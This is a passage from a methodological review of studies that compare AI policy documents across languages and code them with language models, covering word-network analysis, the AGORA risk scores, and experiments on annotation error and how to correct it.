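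| Stage | Studies that reported a check | What could go wrong with AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the documents | About 45% justified the comparability of their samples | Full strategies in one language, summaries for foreigners in another |
| Preparing the text | 5% discussed or showed that it suited comparison across languages | German joins "high-risk AI system" into one compound, and Chinese puts no spaces between words |
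| Choosing and fitting the model | 10% | An encoder represents English better than Swahili |
| Checking the results | 30% compared them with other measures | Good average accuracy hides poor accuracy in one language |

For the last stage, the framework recommends comparing the results with human coding separately for each language. This takes native speakers so much work that the framework hardly recommends studies of more than 50 countries and languages. Researchers who attempt such a study anyway, for example of AI strategies worldwide, should concentrate their checks on a carefully chosen subset.

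The framework also suggests back-translation, which means translating a text into English and back to see whether the meaning survives. This can miss important errors. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. If a translator uses "safety" in a passage about national security, translating "safety" back will probably give *anquan* again. The meaning will seem to have survived, even though the English translation misleads readers.

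### Guo and Zhang's word networks

Guo and Zhang analysed EU, US and Chinese AI policy documents from 2023 to 2025, each in its own language, to find out whether governments mean the same thing by words such as "safety". The Chinese term *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", is central to their comparison.

They first merged certain expressions into single terms, such as "high risk" and "conformity assessment", and used software with a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms to divide the Chinese text into words. Then they moved a window of 15 terms through each set of documents and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They linked terms that did so more often than chance would predict, according to normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

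$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

$P(x)$ and $P(y)$ are the shares of windows that contain each term, and $P(x,y)$ is the share that contain both. Suppose "safety" is in 10 per cent of windows, "testing" in 5 per cent, and both in 2 per cent. If the terms were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5 per cent of windows, so they appear together four times as often as that. The numerator is $\log_2 4 = 2$, the denominator is $-\log_2 0.02 = 5.64$, and the NPMI is 0.35. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the terms never appear apart.

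The table shows how the resulting networks differ. The most connected term links to the largest share of other terms. The most influential term has the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that is higher when a term's links lead to other influential terms.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High-risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Most influential term | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated or synthetic content |
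| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| Next closest | Security (0.319) | Reliability (0.342) | Evaluation (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the US and China regulate different things under the name "AI". The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to optimise sector by sector, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. Guo and Zhang call this difference "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments to the rules cannot overcome it.

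### What is behind the three scores

The published counts allow a closer look at the terms nearest to "safety". The last row follows from the scores but is not in the paper.

| | EU: health | US: robustness | China: stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.517 | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| Windows with this term | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Of these, windows that also have "safety" or *anquan* | 715 (73%) | 14 (93%) | 128 (95%) |
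| All windows that have "safety" or *anquan* | 22% | 14% | 37% |

The American result is very weak. The window moves one term at a time, so each use of a word falls into 15 windows. "Employment", for instance, occurs 16 times and falls into 240 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall into 15, so each almost certainly occurs once in the entire US data. The claim that Americans understand safety as an engineering property therefore depends heavily on one passage, and without it both words would disappear from the list. "Robustness" occurs 31 times in the EU data, which are less than four times as large as the US data.

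The EU result is much more reliable, because "health" occurs 83 times. Part of the association must come from the AI Act's repeated references to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This repetition is a real feature of EU law and supports Guo and Zhang's point that the Act grew out of product regulation.

The Chinese score looks low only because *anquan* is so common. Even if "stability" had always appeared with *anquan*, the NPMI would have been just 0.26. A Chinese word used only once could have scored at most 0.17, too low for the published list of the 20 closest terms, whereas a word used only once ranked first in the US data. NPMI scores from the three networks are therefore not comparable, and even the rankings favour different kinds of words.

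The windows also seem to cover different amounts of text. The 49 terms listed for each jurisdiction make up about 96 per cent of the US data and 80 per cent of the EU data, but only 35 per cent of the Chinese data. The software appears to have dropped most ordinary words from the English documents and kept many more in the Chinese ones. A window of fifteen terms could therefore span a long paragraph of the AI Act but only a sentence or two of a Chinese regulation.

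### Language, document type and the choice of terms

Guo and Zhang see the merging of safety and security in *anquan* as a sign of China's "holistic state logic". But Chinese writers use the same word for both whatever their politics. In the English networks, "safety" and "security" are separate terms, and in the EU network they are close neighbours. A fairer comparison would merge the two English terms as well. Another test would be to build a network from a Chinese translation of the AI Act. If *anquan* became a central term there too, its position in China's documents would reflect the language more than the state.

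The position of *anquan* is not so unusual. It has links to 14 of the 49 other terms, as many as "safety" has in the EU and US networks, though Guo and Zhang call it a "super-node". Only about 5 per cent of the shortest paths between other terms run through it, compared with 29 per cent for "algorithm" and 30 per cent for "R&D", though they also describe it as a bridge between technical and political terms.

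Differences in document type could explain other results. The EU texts include the AI Act, the US texts include an executive order, and the Chinese texts include the Global AI Governance Initiative, which is a declaration. The term "conformity assessment" will naturally be at the centre of the network for a statute that requires such assessments, but not for a declaration. To separate genre from jurisdiction, a researcher could compare Chinese regulations with EU regulations, and declarations with declarations. Measuring how much the EU's own laws and declarations differ from each other would also help.

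Guo and Zhang also shaped the networks directly by choosing which expressions to merge and by protecting terms such as "AI" and "safety", keeping links that the NPMI rule would have removed. This protection makes those terms look better connected. Their main table lists five terms as closest to "safety" in the EU, but leaves out four that score higher than the fifth, including "fundamental rights". The scores have no measure of uncertainty. Rebuilding the networks many times from random samples of passages would provide one, and would identify results like "robustness" that depend on a single use.

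The broader argument may still be right. Readers can see without network analysis that the AI Act's certification procedures differ from China's rules on labelling synthetic content. But the networks add solid evidence only for the EU, and because they cover a single period, they cannot show whether the three powers are converging or diverging.

### What embedding regression would add

Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart published a method in 2023 that could answer the same question with a measure of uncertainty. Embedding regression starts from each separate use of a word. For use $i$ of "safety", the researcher averages the embeddings of the surrounding words to get $\bar{u}_i$, and multiplies this by a matrix $A$ that reduces the influence of words common everywhere. The result represents what "safety" means in that passage, and a regression then relates it to facts about the document:

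$$A\,\bar{u}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{EU}_i + \beta_2\,\text{statute}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\text{EU}_i$ is 1 for an EU document and 0 for an American one, and $\text{statute}_i$ is 1 for a law. Each $\beta$ is a vector, like an embedding, and the length of $\beta_1$ measures how differently the EU and the US use the word in documents of the same type. The length is never negative, so even random differences produce a positive value. To see how large a value chance could produce, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the EU and US labels and recalculates the length.

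This would use all 26 occurrences of "safety" in Guo and Zhang's US data and all 154 in their EU data, instead of relying on whichever rare word appears nearby. But passages from one document are not independent, so the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole documents, which requires a reasonable number of them. With three documents on each side, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels gives the same length, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. The method also cannot separate the effect of jurisdiction from that of document type if every EU document is a law and no US document is.

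Chinese documents would need translation or embeddings aligned across languages. A translator chooses "safety" or "security" for each use of *anquan*, and that choice determines which passages enter the analysis. It would be better to include passages with either English word and have someone who reads Chinese check a sample.

A researcher could also add the year of publication and let the difference between the EU and the US vary by year. If the difference shrank between 2019 and 2025 among documents of the same type, this would be evidence that the EU and the US had converged in how they use the word.

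## Coding AI governance documents with language models

Embeddings can show that two documents are close in meaning without showing which provisions they share. To identify shared provisions, a researcher can have a large language model apply a codebook to each document and return categories or scores, much as a human coder would. This is cheap enough for collections of a thousand documents, and because the model processes whole sentences, it can in principle distinguish a duty from an option.

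In one of the largest projects of this kind, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have scored more than a thousand documents for how well they cover 24 risks. The MIT initiative catalogues risks from AI, and CSET runs the AGORA archive.

### The procedure

The researchers begin with a taxonomy of risks such as fraud, environmental harm and AI systems pursuing their own goals. They write a prompt that explains the categories and the scoring scale, and test it on a few documents that people have also coded. If the results are good enough, they run the model on the whole collection and then spot-check its answers.

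Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, print the project's scale:

| Score | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| 1, no coverage | No mention of the risk |
| 2, minimal coverage | A brief mention of no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures |
| 3, good coverage | Measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more |

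A law that sets out one specific duty in two sentences doesn't fit a score of 2 or 3 very well. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* originally used a five-point scale but switched to three points because the shorter scale was more reliable, according to a summary by the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven. It also revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

In 2025, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2025). They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model since succeeded by newer ones, and ran it on over 950 AGORA documents. In April 2026, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update that covers more than 1,000 documents and also codes attributes such as industry sector and legislative status.

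Other teams give people a larger role. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used the same 24 risks and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model had to quote the passage behind each code and state its confidence. People independently coded a random sample of passages to test whether the model did about as well as a human coder. A reviewer then read everything the model had found on each risk for each company and decided whether the company acknowledged that risk. This review catches passages the model wrongly flagged, but passages it missed are found only if they are in the random sample.

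### What six documents can establish

Each coder scores six documents on 24 risks, producing 144 scores. That is enough to detect a model that does the task very badly. The six reviewers' scores also show how much people disagree, which any fair test of a model has to take into account.

For a single risk, however, each coder gives only six scores. If the documents were a random sample and the model matched the reviewers on all six, it could still be wrong on that risk as much as 39 per cent of the time, because a model with that error rate has a 5 per cent chance of getting six in a row right ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$).

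Rare risks are even harder to test. The model coded only 9 of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues later analysed as mentioning multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. Six documents drawn at random would have about an 8 per cent chance of including any of the nine. The finding that lawmakers neglect this risk therefore depends on a category that the trial may have barely tested.

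Choosing the best of five models on the same documents used to report its accuracy also inflates that figure. If all five had a true accuracy of 80 per cent and made independent errors on the 144 scores, the best of them would be expected to score about 84 per cent. Testing the chosen model on a few new documents would give a fairer estimate. The six trial documents came from US jurisdictions, so they provide no evidence of how well the model codes a Chinese regulation or a translated strategy.

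If every reviewer read every document, the trial took 36 readings. Those 36 readings could instead have covered 18 documents with two readers each, which would have given less information about human disagreement but more about the model's errors.

CSET's announcement of the pilot and the footnote on it in Hung and colleagues' paper both report that Sonnet 4.5 did best, but neither gives the agreement figures that would show how well it did. As with the hand-coded strategies, readers would need a figure for each category.

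The MIT group used a more informative design for a different task, coding reports of AI incidents. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers coded incidents independently and then agreed on consensus labels. The group compared eight models' labels with these and reported exact matches and, for ordered categories, a weighted kappa that penalises errors by the square of their size. On the three-point scale for governance documents, confusing "no coverage" with "good coverage" would count four times as heavily as confusing neighbouring scores.

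Semitsu and colleagues publish scores for governance documents. Their models' scores differed from those of three experts by one to two points on a 0-to-5 scale. The experts' individual scores imply that they differed from one another by about 0.8 points, so part of the gap is ordinary disagreement about what counts as similar.

Those experts, though, worked from machine-written summaries and from activities that ChatGPT-5.2 had extracted and sorted under fifteen headings, rather than from the original documents. All three gave a 0 for inclusive access when they compared the British research agenda with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and a 3 or 4 when they compared it with the 2025 US AI Action Plan. Yet the executive order has a section on equity and civil rights. ChatGPT may have missed those provisions or filed them under another heading, and the experts' close agreement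 would not reveal either mistake.

### What AGORA contains

AGORA collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that directly and substantively address AI. It includes most such laws and regulations that the US federal government has enacted or proposed since 2020, and most such executive orders. It usually leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as rules on bank lending or medical devices.

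Most of the documents come from the United States, and most of those are federal. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classes the vast majority as hard law, meaning legally binding obligations, but only 43 per cent of that hard law is enacted, while 46 per cent is defunct and the rest is still proposed. Since bills that never passed are not binding, "hard law" here must describe a document's form rather than its legal effect.

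Some entries are single sections of larger acts, such as Section 14 of a bill on flood forecasting. The number of documents on a subject depends partly on how Congress groups provisions into bills. If a yearly defence act contributes twenty separate sections, it adds twenty documents on national security, while a long stand-alone bill on health care adds one.

### The most and least covered risks

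In the pilot, the most covered risks were governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort. The 2026 list in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Domains* ranks security first, followed by governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and transparency. The same three risks are at the bottom, along with the centralisation of power and environmental harm.

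It would be a mistake to conclude that lawmakers lost interest in transparency between the two lists. The project had added relatively few documents but had changed the scale and the prompts. The order also depends on whether one counts every mention or only good coverage, as Hung and colleagues' figures for the 684 federal documents show:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
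|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Centralisation of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

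Transparency ranks sixth by mentions but third by good coverage. Competitive dynamics, the risk that a race between developers or states leads to unsafe systems, ranks fourth by mentions and ninth by good coverage, behind several risks not in the table. The broad contrast between security and the lowest-ranked risks holds by both measures.

The taxonomy defines governance failure as regulation and oversight that cannot keep up with AI. The scoring rules require a document to explain how governance might fail, so describing a new committee or reporting duty is not enough. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to report coverage when a document merely contains governance-related language, which nearly every law does. The *Risk Domains* page says that the model's understanding of the category is "not correct enough" to conclude that governance failure is among the most covered.

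The project team describes the scores as indicative of broad patterns rather than precise measurements, and warns that they don't represent AI governance worldwide. A systematic validation study is still under way, so for now the team uses spot checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool. Spot checks are good for that purpose, but they don't give an error rate unless the team picks documents at random and records the correct scores as well as the mistakes. Documents that the team has used to revise the prompt are also no longer a fair test of it.

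### From scores to policy gaps

Hung and colleagues took these scores a step further in September 2026. They compared how often federal documents mention 14 sectors of the economy with how vulnerable 272 experts consider each sector to each risk. The experts had answered anonymously over three rounds and rated vulnerability from 1 to 5. For risk $i$ and sector $j$, the paper calculates

$$AD_{ij} = \frac{v_{ij} - 1}{4} - \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

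Here $v_{ij}$ is the experts' rating, $n_i$ is the number of documents that mention the risk, and $n_{ij}$ is the number that mention both the risk and the sector. For example, the experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, a rating of 5, which is rescaled to 1. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20 per cent also mention finance, so the divergence is 0.8.

A further version accounts for depth by replacing the share of documents $s$ with $\sqrt{s\,(0.1 + 0.9D)}$, where $D$ is the proportion of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that give good coverage. If $D$ were 0.4 for finance and fraud, the coverage value would be 0.30 and the divergence 0.7. The paper then squares the divergences for the 24 risks, averages them and takes the square root to get one figure per sector. Squaring removes the sign, so a sector that receives far more attention than its rating suggests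 can get the same figure as one that receives far less.

Finance and health care had the largest gaps. Hung and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the two sectors are underregulated, because AGORA leaves out the extensive general rules that apply to both. They also acknowledge that a vulnerability rating and a share of documents are in different units, so the results can only rank sectors.

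The shares also need a baseline. The paper reports that public administration appears in more than half of the documents in every risk domain. This is roughly what one would expect if risks and sectors were unrelated, because public administration appears in 57 per cent of all documents (392 of 684). Finance appears in 14 per cent of all documents (93 of 684) and 20 per cent of those on fraud, so its share there is higher than usual, though the formula gives a large gap.

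The fraud result may also be mislabelled. The appendix prints the definition of fraud under the heading for cyberattacks and weapons, and vice versa. If only the definitions are swapped, the results are unaffected. If the scores are swapped too, the 20 per cent describes documents about cyberattacks and weapons, and it would be much less surprising that few of them mention banks. Reading a dozen of the documents would show which is the case.

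Hung and colleagues don't propagate classification error into their results, and they leave this and more extensive validation to future work. Their robustness checks change the 0.1 in the depth formula to 0.05 and leave out AI welfare, which no document mentions. They don't run a similar check without governance failure, although that category has the known fault and the abstract lists governance among the risks that receive more attention. Errors in the scores also affect the sector gaps, because every document wrongly marked as covering a risk enters the denominator of each sector's share.

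A warning can get lost between studies. The one about governance failure appears next to the scores on the project's website, but a reader of the later paper sees 267 documents and a depth of 40 per cent without it. Readers of a convergence study that reused the scores would be even less likely to see the warning.

### Which model flattens the differences?

Carvão and three co-authors also had a language model score policies against a rubric, then questioned the results. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), they compared six commercial language models with a scoring system of their own to measure how much a policy emphasises five goals: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, safety and security, and civil and human rights.

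Their system splits each policy into overlapping 200-word passages and calculates an embedding for each one. It compares these with the embeddings of 31 rubric items, such as testing requirements or export controls, and keeps the score of the closest passage for each item. It then combines the item scores into a weighted score for each goal. For instance, testing counts for 25 per cent of the safety and security score, and whistleblower protection counts for 10 per cent. The system doesn't distinguish between a provision that promotes something and one that restricts it.

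The commercial models scored the same items from 0 to 100, all using one prompt that imitated a policy analyst's request. The detailed benchmark covers five policies, including the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms. The embedding system scored the act 50.3 for antitrust and 39.2 for industrial policy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored it 100 and 2.5, and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored it 100 and 0. The team concludes that commercial models "flatten" policies by picking up the main theme and suppressing the others. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 flattened policies less than the other commercial models did.

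In one case, the published scores suggest that the embedding system understates the difference between two policies. It gave the AI provisions of a US defence act 49.3 for antitrust, only a point below its score for the Digital Markets Act, which is largely about competition. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the defence act a 0.

The method is probably the reason. Most of the system's scores fall between 40 and 65, and the team acknowledges that embeddings can compress similarities into a narrow range. Keeping only the closest passage also favours long documents, because each extra passage is another chance of a high score. The defence act's score of 49 for antitrust would mean very little if an unrelated law, such as one on fisheries, scored 45.

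The embedding system is not an independent standard for judging the commercial models, because the team wrote its rubric and adjusted its weights partly based on the same 91 policies it then used to test the system. The highest score matched the expected goal for 73 of them, which shows that the system is internally consistent but not that its scores are correct. The 20 policies chosen as examples of safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3). The team attributes this to real overlap between the two subjects, which is plausible, but a system that couldn't distinguish them would produce the same result.

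Twenty-four experts commented on the rubric in interviews but did not score the benchmark policies. If several experts scored them without seeing any model's answers, their scores would provide the missing standard. The team says the comparison doesn't show that its system is superior. It recommends commercial models for exploring documents and systems like its own for formal scoring, though there is little evidence for the second recommendation.

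The 883 AGORA documents provide a somewhat better test, because most of them were not used to build the system. The embedding system, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 assigned similar numbers of documents to antitrust, industrial policy and civil rights, and differed mainly on whether to put documents under safety or national security. Similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, however, because two models could each assign 200 documents to industrial policy without assigning the same 200.

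The benchmark shows that the choice of commercial model matters. Given the same prompt and the same defence act, Gemini scored national security at 71.3 and DeepSeek scored it at 38.75, so a convergence study would have to use the same model for both dates it compares.

### Coverage in one country at one time

These projects provide very little evidence about convergence between countries. The MIT and CSET map pools documents from several years in a snapshot taken on 23 March 2026. Hung and colleagues use only US federal documents. Carvão and colleagues' 91 policies include four from the EU, one from the UK and one international standard, and their selection from AGORA excludes foreign governments.

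The map's charts can separate documents by jurisdiction, but using them to compare the United States with other jurisdictions could mislead. Many of the archive's American documents are bills that never passed. If its foreign documents are mostly well-known laws, the comparison would partly be between bills and laws. The foreign documents were also selected for an American archive, so they may not be typical of their countries.

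The data are better suited to a question about the United States alone. A researcher could score enacted federal laws from 2020 and 2025 in one run, with the same model and prompt, to see whether attention to the 24 risks had changed. Measuring convergence between countries this way would require matching documents from each country at both dates.

Even then, equal scores would show equal attention rather than equal policy, since a ban on a technology and a detailed scheme for permitting it could both get a 3.

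## Experiments on errors in language-model coding and how to correct them

Researchers usually code documents to compare them, for instance to see whether EU documents cover a risk more often than American ones, or whether that difference has shrunk. Even when a model codes most documents correctly, the comparison can still be wrong. Several teams have tested how often this happens and how to correct for it. They mostly used tweets, news articles and party manifestos, so their error rates may not apply to AI strategies and laws, but the causes of the errors probably do.

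### How often the conclusions are wrong

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels. They counted the model's result as wrong if the two regressions gave different results for whether there was a statistically significant difference, or for its direction.

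The best models gave wrong conclusions for about 31 per cent of hypotheses. The smallest did so for about 50 per cent, close to the 53 per cent from random labels. GPT-4o had the lowest rate. It produced a significant difference in 26 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32 per cent of cases and reversed its direction in another 4 per cent. The overall rate weights the two kinds of case equally, so it is $(26 + 32 + 4)/2$, or 31 per cent.

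The rate varied by task, from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent, with some models, for political ideology, factual accuracy and framing (how a text presents an issue). Deciding what a strategy commits a government to is probably closer to judging ideology and framing than to detecting humour. In one task, even labels that scored 93 out of 100 on a measure combining precision and recall led to wrong conclusions half the time.

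Estimates of the size of a difference were even worse. When GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size was within 10 per cent of the true size in only 2.7 per cent of cases. This result matters more for convergence studies than the 31 per cent figure because sigma-convergence depends on the size of differences.

Part of the 31 per cent comes from a strict definition of error. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the model counts as wrong, although the two results are nearly the same. Wrong conclusions were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the error rate approached 70 per cent. But they also occurred far from the threshold, and the overall rate changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

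They also found that high agreement between human coders on a task did not predict a low risk of wrong conclusions. This is less surprising given that they had removed texts on which the coders disagreed. Most of the tasks with an agreement figure therefore had perfect agreement, which left little variation to correlate with the risk. The result is still a good reason not to give a task to a model merely because people find it easy.

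Researchers can often get a significant result by changing the model or prompt. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 per cent. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a study of whether Russian economic news attributes good and bad news alike to officials. Two models estimated effects with opposite signs and disagreed on half of the news fragments. A convergence study should therefore fix its models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

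All these models are old now. Larger models made fewer errors in Baumann and colleagues' test, so today's best may well have an error rate below 31 per cent. The gains were shrinking, though. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family cut the rate only from 37 to 32 per cent. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole test with models released in 2026, and the experiments on newer models address narrower questions.

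### How false positives shrink a gap

Errors can distort a comparison even if they average out to zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows this with a model that scores one group too high by $\delta/2$ and another too low by $\delta/2$. The average error is zero, but the estimated gap between the groups is off by $\delta$. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same point about models that are 95 per cent accurate. If such a model codes 100 EU documents and 100 American ones, and all ten of its errors are false positives among the American documents, those errors alone create a ten-point gap.

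Errors that are equally common in both groups also distort a gap, usually by shrinking it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's model, for instance, over-reports governance failure. Suppose a model detects 95 per cent of the documents that really cover a risk (its sensitivity) but also reports coverage in 30 per cent of those that don't (its false-positive rate). If 40 per cent of American documents and 80 per cent of EU documents cover the risk, the model will report

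$$0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.30 \times 0.6 = 0.56 \qquad 0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.30 \times 0.2 = 0.82$$

The true gap is 40 points, but the gap in the model's labels is 26. False positives raise the American share more because more American documents lack coverage and can be mislabeled as having it.

In general, if $p$ is the true share, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the observed share $q$ is

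$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p) = f + (s - f)\,p$$

When a researcher subtracts one group's share from the other's, the $f$ at the front cancels:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} \times (s - f)$$

Here $s - f$ is 0.65, and $40 \times 0.65 = 26$. The standard deviation of countries' shares shrinks by the same factor. Rearranging the formula for $q$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

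The correction turns 0.56 back into $0.26/0.65 = 0.40$ and 0.82 back into $0.52/0.65 = 0.80$. But dividing by 0.65 also makes the random error in each share about 1.5 times as large.

The rule and the correction both assume that the model's error rates are the same in every group compared. If the rates are also the same at both dates, a convergence study is fairly safe, because the errors shrink the measured spread by the same factor each time and do not affect its percentage change. But false positives could easily become more common over time, for instance if recent documents contain more general discussion of governance. In the next table, the true shares stay at 40 and 80 per cent.

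| | False-positive rate | Observed shares | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early documents | 10% | 44% and 78% | 34 points |
| Late documents | 30% | 56% and 82% | 26 points |

The gap seems to have closed by almost a quarter although no government has changed anything.

Applying the correction with the wrong error rates can widen a false gap between countries. Suppose 40 per cent of documents in both countries cover the risk, but the false-positive rate is 10 per cent in one country and 30 per cent in the other. The observed shares are 44 and 56 per cent, a false gap of 12 points. A researcher who assumes a false-positive rate of 30 per cent for both will adjust the first share to 22 per cent and the second to 40, which increases the false gap to 18 points. Estimating the rates separately for each group and date avoids this, but requires hand-coded documents from each group and date.

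### A correct total can hide large errors

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) measured both kinds of error for three small open models on tweets. It tested for social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable rather than the most accurate one. The models erred in different directions. Zephyr missed 73 per cent of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the others, while a Mistral model missed 5 per cent of hateful tweets but flagged 60 per cent of the harmless ones.

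Zephyr labelled 43 per cent of the tweets as hate speech, which was exactly the right share, but only because two kinds of error cancelled out. It missed 32 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the non-hateful ones. By the rule above, $s - f$ is $0.68 - 0.24$, or about 0.44, so a 40-point gap between two groups of tweets would appear as about 18 points. A correct overall count is therefore poor evidence that a model is accurate enough for a study that compares groups.

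All three models also moved strong opinions towards the middle. Of the tweets about abortion, 67.5 per cent opposed it, but the models classified only 28 to 44 per cent as opposed and labelled too many as neutral. None of the four prompts tested fixed this. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the Mistral model's estimate from 44 to 54 per cent, while a prompt stressing safety and fairness lowered it to 37 per cent.

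If a model did the same with AI policy, it would code both a strict ban and an outspoken rejection of regulation as moderate, and governments would look more alike than they are. That is speculative. The three models have only 7 billion parameters each and are far behind current ones, and Kotte acknowledges that they differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that safety training causes the bias. Still, researchers can easily reuse the method of reporting misses and false alarms separately for each group.

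### When the text says nothing

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found one way that error rates can differ between groups. They tested whether current models label what a text contains or what the models have learned elsewhere. For 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. They also used each text with up to four control names, including an invented one. Since the rest of the text was identical, any difference in the labels had to come from the name.

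Some texts contradicted the facts about the famous person they named, for example by describing them as a plumber in Winnipeg. None of the three models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) used a remembered fact when coding these texts. Other texts left out the person's occupation, age and country, and the models were instructed to answer that these could not be determined. Claude and Gemini did so every time. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used their name than when it used an invented one, their age bracket 14.9 points more often and their country 6.8 points more often. For example, it answered that Sheryl Crow works in entertainment when given a text stating that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden.

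Almost 99 per cent of these unsupported labels were true of the famous person, so a researcher who checked them against an encyclopedia would have found few errors. A human coder who recognised the name might have made the same mistake.

The effect on occupation rose from 17 to 29 points when the instructions promised a bonus for choosing a specific category instead of "cannot determine", and to 26 points when they warned that the project would remove inaccurate annotators. Asking a model to be accurate can therefore make it less accurate if the prompt doesn't define accuracy as faithfulness to the text.

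Replacing the name with a placeholder removed the effect completely. So did reminding the model that the person might share a name with a public figure and that it should label only what the text contained. However, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 86 to 78 per cent in texts that indicated gender. With names masked, its accuracy was 100 per cent.

Wang and Song studied people in texts of a sentence or two. We can only infer that a model would do the same with the EU's AI Act or Anthropic's safety framework, but the worry is reasonable. The risk is greater for companies' frameworks, because a model that has learned about a company's latest framework could attribute later commitments to an earlier version and so hide a real change. A model could also wrongly attribute commitments to famous documents more often than to obscure ones. Suppose that 40 per cent of the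 documents in a famous group and 40 per cent in an obscure group contain a commitment. If the model wrongly adds it to 17 per cent of the remaining famous documents but to none of the obscure ones, the famous group's share will appear to be about 50 per cent, while the obscure group's will stay at 40.

Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a well-known law or framework. They would first ask the model to describe the document, to confirm that it recognises the name. They would then delete every passage on one subject, such as penalties or outside testing, and ask the model what the document requires on that subject. The correct answer would be "not stated". The model would get the same text under its real name, under the name of an invented country or company, and with the name masked. The effect would appear as more answers from memory under the real name.

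Masking would be harder than with people, because a phrase like "Responsible Scaling Officer" identifies Anthropic even without the company's name. The test should therefore include a version that replaces such terms with neutral ones.

### Model error or an unclear codebook

These researchers mostly treat human labels as the truth, except for Wang and Song, who knew the right answers because they wrote the texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that researchers should stop assuming that human labels are correct. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three of them, all doctoral students, coded the texts without discussing them, and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, coded the same texts with the same codebooks.

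Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and corrects for chance, like kappa, but can handle several coders. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the average alpha was 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models, leaving out one old model. In the other seven, it was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models. The models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that the people disagreed on as on other texts. 165 online workers who coded some of the texts agreed with the students much less than the models did.

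Nakamura and colleagues favor the explanation that many texts and coding rules are ambiguous. When they rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models nearly matched that level. Two of the weakest models did worse with the longer instructions.

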